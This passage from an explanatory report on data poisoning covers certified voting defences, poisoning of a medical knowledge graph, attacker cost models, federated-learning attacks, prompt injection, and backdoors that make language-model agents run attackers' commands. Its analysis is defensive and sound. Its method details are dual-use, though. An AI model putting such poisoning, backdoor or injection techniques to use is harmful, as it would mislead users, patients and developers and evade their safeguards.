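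The columns on the right show the results when the developer knows that the pictures are untampered and only the labels are suspect. All the models can then learn first from all 50,000 pictures without their labels, and each needs only a few labels to finish training. With 250 models, accuracy rises from 55.65% to 90.33% and the number of tolerated changes from 5 to 124. If the developer is wrong and the attacker could add pictures, the larger guarantee no longer applies.

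Later work modestly improved the voting itself. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data more finely and gives each model a combination of overlapping parts. This raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer by at most 3.87 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on German traffic signs, with the same accuracy on clean data. Further gains may be limited, because Wang and colleagues show that if their lethal dose conjecture is true, voting among the most data-efficient learners already comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer who wants much more protection would then have to look outside the data or find a learner that needs fewer examples.

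Starting from a pretrained model can reduce the number of examples needed, but it changes what the guarantee covers. If all 250 models start from the same pretrained weights, a backdoor in those weights can affect every vote. The guarantee still limits the harm from records in the developer's own dataset, but it gives her no protection against whoever published the weights.

Voting is a poor fit for pretraining a large language model. To protect an answer against 250 added documents, the developer needs a lead of 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models that all agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model among 500 models gives each one 520 million tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model in their experiment. Training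 all 500 would take less computing power than training the single large model, but each would be much worse at writing, and voting wouldn't make up for what each had failed to learn.

### When the outside source fails

An outside source is useful only if the attacker can't also write to it. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues tested this on a knowledge graph that a program had built from the abstracts of 3,818,528 medical papers. Researchers can use such a graph to rank thousands of drugs by how relevant they seem to a disease. The team had a language model write a false abstract for each of many drug-disease pairs, and added the abstracts to the collection one at a time. For 71.3% of the pairs, that one abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

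The attack had less effect when a separate program screened new links strictly. It also had less effect on graphs built from peer-reviewed articles than on graphs of the same size built from preprints (papers posted before any review), and less on larger, more varied graphs than on smaller ones. Rare and newly introduced drugs were the easiest to promote, presumably because the graph held few true links to compete with the false one, as with a rare word in the spam filter. Even a strict check by GPT-4 missed 78.2% of the false abstracts.

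Yang and colleagues measured rankings and didn't attack the screen that Alber and colleagues built. A graph whose links medical experts have checked one by one would be harder to poison. Still, the result shows how a check can lose its independence without anyone noticing. A developer might train a language model on medical abstracts and then screen its answers against a graph built from the same abstracts. One false paper could then put its claim into both the model and the graph meant to catch it, even though the developer would appear to have two sources of knowledge.

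Outside knowledge also covers only part of what a model does. A medical graph doesn't help against a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. The rule that stop signs have eight sides can keep a model from mistaking a round sign for a stop sign, but German 30 and 80 km/h speed limit signs are both round, so a rule about shape can't catch an attacker who swaps their labels. The developer would need a separate way to read the numbers.

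Sometimes the outside source is wrong. Stop signs in Japan are red triangles that point downwards, so a system that requires eight sides would reject them all. A medical knowledge graph from last year would mark a correct answer as wrong if it concerned a treatment that doctors adopted this spring. If the developer gives the graph priority over the model, patients won't hear about the treatment until somebody updates the graph. If she lets the model override the graph whenever the training data contain enough new documents in favour of a drug, an attacker can get past the graph by writing those documents.

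## Threat models for deployed systems

Every defence takes money or people's time, or makes the system less accurate, so the owner of a system has to decide which attackers to defend against. Her threat model records that decision. For the door at Alice's office, she would probably start with the people who could break in, such as burglars, employees with passwords, and hackers who know of a bug in the software. But the door learned what Alice looks like from photographs, so the list should also include anyone who could get a photograph into the collection.

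### An attacker who only supplies records

An outsider who poisons a dataset doesn't trigger the usual security alerts. The system's owner may monitor for logins from unusual locations or changes to program files, but the attacker causes neither, because the owner's own software collects the poisoned record and trains on it.

An attacker may need very little knowledge of the system. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack *black-box* if the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, and they consider such attacks the most practical because they use only the access that ordinary users have. The attack that used 250 documents to teach language models to produce gibberish fits this description, since Souly and colleagues didn't need the models' weights to write the documents. Knowledge of the system does make some attacks easier, such as the one for which Shafahi and colleagues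 computed a single dog picture from a network's parameters.

Unlike a burglar, who has to come while the door is in use, the attacker has to supply the false photograph before training, which may be months before anyone installs the door. By the time the door opens for Bob, the attacker may have closed the account he used. The door's log will show only a man walking up to a camera. To investigate, the owner needs a history of her training data as well as a log of the running system.

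In the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, the attackers waited until a system was in service and relied on it to keep learning. Some industrial plants are exposed in the same way, because their attack detectors retrain on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes in the equipment. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which someone imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is retraining. The detector learns to treat these signals as normal and ignores them when the real attack begins.

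A system's security boundary includes everyone who can write to its sources, and often the owner can't name them all. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the origins of a typical machine-learning system. For image tasks, developers usually start with ImageNet, whose 14 million pictures other people have labelled by hand, and add the data their own task needs. They also download pretrained models and code libraries. In Lohn's example of a language system, the components come through Microsoft, Facebook, Google, Amazon and Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and datasets. Almost a thousand people had contributed to Hugging Face's code alone. Lohn considers it virtually impossible to find out who has shaped every part of such a system. A developer can still list her sources and note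 whether each one's contributors are employees, registered users or the general public.

A deployed model is harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can correct the faulty lines and send out a patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 workshop of security, legal and government experts held by CSET and Stanford University. It warns that fixing a model may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its normal work, and that sometimes no fix is feasible. Musser and colleagues expect some owners to keep running systems with known weaknesses and try to limit the harm instead.

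Retraining doesn't help if the false records are still in the dataset, because the new model will probably learn the same thing, so the owner has to find them first. Vassilev and colleagues describe *poison forensics*, which traces a mistake in the deployed model back to the training records responsible. Reverting to an earlier model is quicker, but it works only if that model was trained before the false records were added, and the owner may not know when that was.

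### Other ways to attack the same system

An attacker can corrupt the training data, manipulate the input, tamper with the finished weights or change the training code, and will choose whichever is easiest for the purpose. People sometimes wrongly take Comiter's argument to mean that an attacker has to go through the data.

For many purposes an input attack is cheaper. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, point out that someone using a backdoor has to alter the training data and then alter the input as well, whereas an input attack needs only the second step. There are already patches that cause mistakes in unmodified image classifiers, and those that work on many different pictures typically change between 2% and 10% of the image. A backdoor whose trigger is that large gains the attacker nothing. It becomes worthwhile when the trigger has to be small or inconspicuous. (Designing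 a patch usually requires some access to the model, though some patches designed on one model also work on others.)

Practitioners' answers suggest that more systems are open to input attacks than to the usual kind of backdoor. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry. For 34.6% of them, outsiders had the access needed for an input attack that doesn't require seeing inside the model. Only 4.7% said outsiders could reach both the training data and the deployed system's inputs, as the usual kind of backdoor requires.

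Poisoning the training data has an advantage when the attacker can't control the model's later input. A carmaker that wants chatbots to recommend its cars can't edit the questions that millions of customers type, but it could try to poison the chatbots' training data. Similarly, someone can use mislabelled training photographs to get a face-recognition door to admit him without wearing anything on his face.

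The main alternative to poisoning a language model is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in a web page or document that the system fetches for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The victim is often the user, who might get a false summary, a recommendation for a fraudulent product, or an agent that carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

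An attacker who poisons training data to make a model respond to a rare trigger must still place that trigger where the agent will read it. If he can do that, he could place an instruction there instead, without poisoning anything. That would often be the better choice, since the rare trigger seldom worked in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Poisoning looks more useful if a filter screens incoming text for suspicious instructions, because a trigger need not resemble an instruction. It also looks more useful if the trigger is ordinary text that will appear on the user's computer anyway, as in the more successful version of their attack.

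Tampering with weights suits someone who can publish a model that other people will adopt. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants said they took models from third parties and fine-tuned them, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. The publisher doesn't need to work out how many false records are enough, because he can keep adjusting the weights until the backdoor works. Lohn adds that the publisher could release a clean dataset alongside a model trained on a malicious one, so a customer who inspected every record would find nothing wrong.

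Training code is another route for attackers, who have used ordinary software libraries this way for years. Lohn describes Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, whose tired volunteer author handed it to another volunteer. The new maintainer soon altered the code to steal Bitcoin. Other attackers publish malicious libraries under names that resemble popular ones and wait for someone to mistype a name. In 2016 a student infected 23 US government accounts and two military ones this way.

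These attackers changed software and had no interest in models, but the same access would let them interfere with training. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack on *dropout*, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step. An attacker who controls the random choices can make the model worse at recognising particular classes without altering any training records.

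An attacker who can run code on the developer's computer can also steal data, passwords or the model itself, which may be more profitable than planting a backdoor. Poisoning is therefore most attractive to attackers who have no better access or whose goals require a changed model.

### What an attacker can afford

A threat model also needs a limit on how much of the training data the attacker can alter, and for years researchers set that limit high. Grosse and colleagues compared their survey with an earlier review of the research literature. In 13 of the 16 papers on general poisoning in that review, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three he altered more. He also altered between 10% and 30% in 20 of the 32 papers on backdoors.

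By contrast, about 72% of the practitioners said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that it was publicly accessible. When asked how much of their training data came from public sources, 30.3% said none and 20.4% said less than 10%. At most 10.7% gave a figure between 10% and 30%, the range that researchers had studied most.

However, a closed dataset can still contain public data. Among participants whose finished dataset was off limits to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but about 42% used at least some, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker who can't edit these companies' files may still be able to edit the web pages the data came from.

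About a fifth of the survey's participants didn't say how much public data they used, and nobody knows what quality checks the companies apply to it. The share of public data is only an upper limit on how much an attacker could change. A company might take 80% of its data from the web, while a particular attacker controls one page in a million.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov take a more practical approach to budgets. Their method, Mithridates, measures how much poison a training process can take before the model learns a backdoor. It works as follows:

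1. The engineer chooses a very easy backdoor, with a trigger covering 5–10% of each input.
2. She plants it in a rising percentage of the training records and trains a model each time.
3. She notes the lowest percentage at which the backdoor suddenly starts to work, which they call the *resistance point*.
4. She searches for training settings that raise the resistance point without much loss of accuracy.

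Realistic backdoors use smaller triggers or more complicated behaviour, so they should need more poisoned records than the easy backdoor. If so, the resistance point is a cautious estimate even for attacks unknown to the engineer. In experiments, better settings raised resistance by a factor of three to five and slightly reduced accuracy. Engineers already search for good settings, so looking for ones that raise resistance adds much less work than defences that train a thousand models or make training up to 12 times slower.

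Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that an attacker's costs are roughly proportional to the size of the subset of training data he compromises. This is reasonable for a dataset collected from social media, where the attacker has to create each account and hide it from moderators. The assumption fits other routes less well. For example, an attacker who buys a lapsed domain can supply thousands of images for one annual fee.

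Stating the resistance point as a percentage can also mislead. Suppose an engineer tests a sample of 10,000 records and finds a resistance point of 0.5%, or 50 records. She plans to train on a million records and concludes that an attacker will need 5,000. But if the number stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors, he will still need only about 50. The resistance point has fallen to 0.005%, and she has overestimated the number of records he needs by a factor of 100. Better training settings might triple that number to 150, which is a real improvement, but an attacker with a program that posts comments could still easily produce that many. She could avoid the overestimate by testing at full size, if she can afford it, and recording the result as a number of records.

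For an outsider, the total cost is roughly

cost = F + c × k/q

where k is the number of false records that must reach the dataset, q is the probability that one attempt succeeds in putting a record there, c is the average cost of an attempt, and F covers preparations such as writing the program. For web comments, q was only about 0.0013. The size of the dataset matters only if it changes k. Limits on posting raise c, and stricter filters lower q. A developer can often do something about both, while k is harder for her to estimate because it depends on what the attacker wants. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attack makes sense only if its benefit exceeds its cost, so she also needs some idea of what success would be worth to him.

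### A billion phones

The argument that researchers overestimate attackers is most detailed for *federated learning*, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Google's Gboard keyboard uses it to predict the next word. A server sends the current model to a small selection of phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its owner's typing and sends back an *update*, the change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round.

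*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that research on leading attacks assumed the attacker controlled up to 25% of the participants. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of about $25 for a cheap device, those phones would cost over $6 billion. The attacker could rent hacked phones instead, but would have to hide them from security software and keep the attack code compatible with every new version of the app. Anyone able to do this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

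They propose much lower limits. Someone who only puts false data on phones might reach 0.1% of the participants, which for Gboard is still a million phones. Someone who breaks into the phones and writes the updates directly might reach 0.01%. The table gives the accuracy of models trained with plain averaging and no other defence.

| Task | No attack | False data from 0.1% of participants | Tampered updates from 0.01% of participants |
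|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Tampered updates did more damage than false data on every task, even when the attacker controlled only a tenth as many participants. An attacker who has broken into a phone can send any numbers as an update, while one who only supplies false data is limited to the updates the phone's own software produces from it.

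A simple defence removes most of this power. The server sets a maximum length τ for an update and replaces any longer update u with

u × τ/‖u‖

which points in the same direction but has length τ. With defences of this kind, even attackers who controlled 1% of the participants usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute was also highly effective against false data.

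Shejwalkar and colleagues make a good case that earlier papers assumed too powerful an attacker. Their claim that federated learning is "highly robust" without extra defences is harder to accept for tampered updates, since losing nine or ten points of accuracy is serious for most products. They also assume the service already has adequate protection against fake accounts. Their experiments used between 1,000 and 34,000 simulated participants, far fewer than a service like Gboard has.

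More importantly, they studied only attacks that lower accuracy in general. Honest updates counteract such an attack on every input, so a tiny minority of phones unsurprisingly achieves little. Honest updates do much less to counteract a backdoor with a rare trigger, and these results don't show how many phones an attacker would need to plant one. Somewhat reassuringly, Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors in federated learning fade when the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly.

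Shejwalkar and colleagues explain why a small drop in overall accuracy might go unnoticed. If the training data was clean at first, the model's owner will see accuracy fall from 85% to 80% after it is poisoned. But if the data was poisoned from the beginning, she may never see accuracy above 80% and will assume that the task is difficult.

### What companies and official texts say

Companies took an interest in poisoning before most of them could do anything about it. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, more than any other attack, and none chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. The researchers suspected that the fame of Microsoft's chatbot Tay contributed to the concern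 about poisoning.

Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. One security analyst worried more about fraudulent emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Another respondent bought machine learning as a service and expected the supplier to take care of the problem. The sample was small, contained no startups and was weighted heavily towards security-conscious fields, so the typical company of 2020 was probably even less prepared.

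*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later, larger survey, confirmed that poisoning was the threat companies feared most. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites another study, with 72 participants, which concluded that practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they prioritized making their systems work. Fear of poisoning doesn't show how common it is, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that they knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a production model.

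Much of the official advice is optional. The NIST document by Vassilev and colleagues states that its guidance is voluntary and has no legal force. It also sets no acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use. NIST's web page for the document lists corrections to the March 2025 edition but no successor. The EU's AI Act is more binding. Grosse and colleagues noted, when it was still a proposal, that it required security and vulnerability assessments.

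Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. To reduce the risk, they suggest controlling who can access the training data, checking and cleaning the data, and keeping evidence of its origin and integrity.

The document is less consistent about how likely poisoning is. It describes poisoning as difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process, but elsewhere, citing the work on lapsed domains, it warns that someone with limited money could control part of the public datasets that developers use. Both statements can be true of different systems. An attacker would struggle to get a false record into a bank's payment history but could put one on the web in a few minutes, although it may never reach a dataset.

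### Three systems compared

The table applies these considerations to a spam filter that learns from user reports, a hospital classifier trained on the hospital's own labelled scans, and a language-model agent pretrained on the web. The entries describe typical cases, so a particular system could differ.

| | Spam filter | Hospital classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write records | Anyone with an email account | Staff who take, label or store scans, and suppliers with access to the hospital's systems | Anyone who can add text to a page that the developer collects |
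| How much evidence contradicts a false record | Plenty for common words, none for an invented one | Plenty for common conditions, little for rare ones | Plenty for well-known facts, none for a rare trigger |
| What outside knowledge can check the result | Staff who read a sample of messages, lists of known senders | Biopsies, later scans, a second radiologist | Tests for code, fixed limits on commands, a person's approval |
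| When the attack must happen | At any time before the attacker sends his mail, because the filter keeps learning | Before training or retraining | Before the developer collects the page, perhaps long before release |
| How to recover | Discard reports from suspicious accounts and retrain | Remove the affected scans, retrain and recheck patients | Restrict the agent, then retrain against the behaviour or return to an older model |

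The spam filter is the easiest of the three to reach and probably the easiest to repair. Its owner can limit the number of reports counted from each account, for example to ten a day. In the simple filter described earlier, an attacker needed 3,601 false reports to get the word "winner" past it, so he would now need 361 accounts to do it in a day. The limit doesn't stop him from getting an invented word past the filter, because that takes only one false report. The owner could ignore new words until several established accounts had reported them, but the filter would then be slower to learn from honest reports of a new kind of spam. Even if she removes every false report, the attacker can open new accounts and start again.

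Of the three systems, the hospital classifier best fits Comiter's description of a model with no other source of knowledge, at least if the hospital trains it from scratch. It learns which shadows are tumours only from the labels. Yet it may be the hardest of the three for a stranger to poison, because a stranger can't add a scan to the training data by publishing a web page. A threat model therefore has to consider separately how much a model depends on its data and how many people can write to that data.

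The people who can edit the hospital's data are mostly insiders, and one of them could do the most harm with the fewest false labels by targeting rare conditions. If only 20 scans in the archive show a certain tumour, a technician who relabels 15 of them as healthy has changed most of what the classifier can learn about it. A test set from the same archive might contain the same false labels. Comparing the labels with biopsy results would reveal the problem if the technician can't edit the laboratory's files.

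Several hospitals might train a model together through federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false data from participants had no effect on general accuracy in arrangements with up to a hundred institutions. They also consider tampered updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. These findings are reassuring about a hospital that wants to ruin the shared model, but less so about a technician who falsifies data to make the model fail on a single medical condition, because the researchers didn't test attacks of that kind.

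Retraining the classifier may take only a few days, but the hospital also has to decide whether to recheck the scans the faulty model has already classified. If it has classified 200 a day for three months, that is about 18,000 scans. Records of which scans the technician handled would narrow the search to patients who might have the condition he mislabelled.

The agent has the largest group of possible contributors and is the most expensive to repair. Its developer can use targeted training only if she knows what the backdoor does. If she knows only that something is wrong, she may have to retrain the agent on text she trusts more, and she still can't be sure that text is clean.

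Limits on what the agent may do are quicker to put in place. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. For example, the operating system could block the agent from sending files outside the company unless a person approves. The block works the same way whether the attempt came from a poisoned document, a prompt injection or tampered weights, so the developer doesn't need to know which. But it also interrupts the agent when the user does want to send a file, and someone who has to approve forty requests a day may soon stop reading them.
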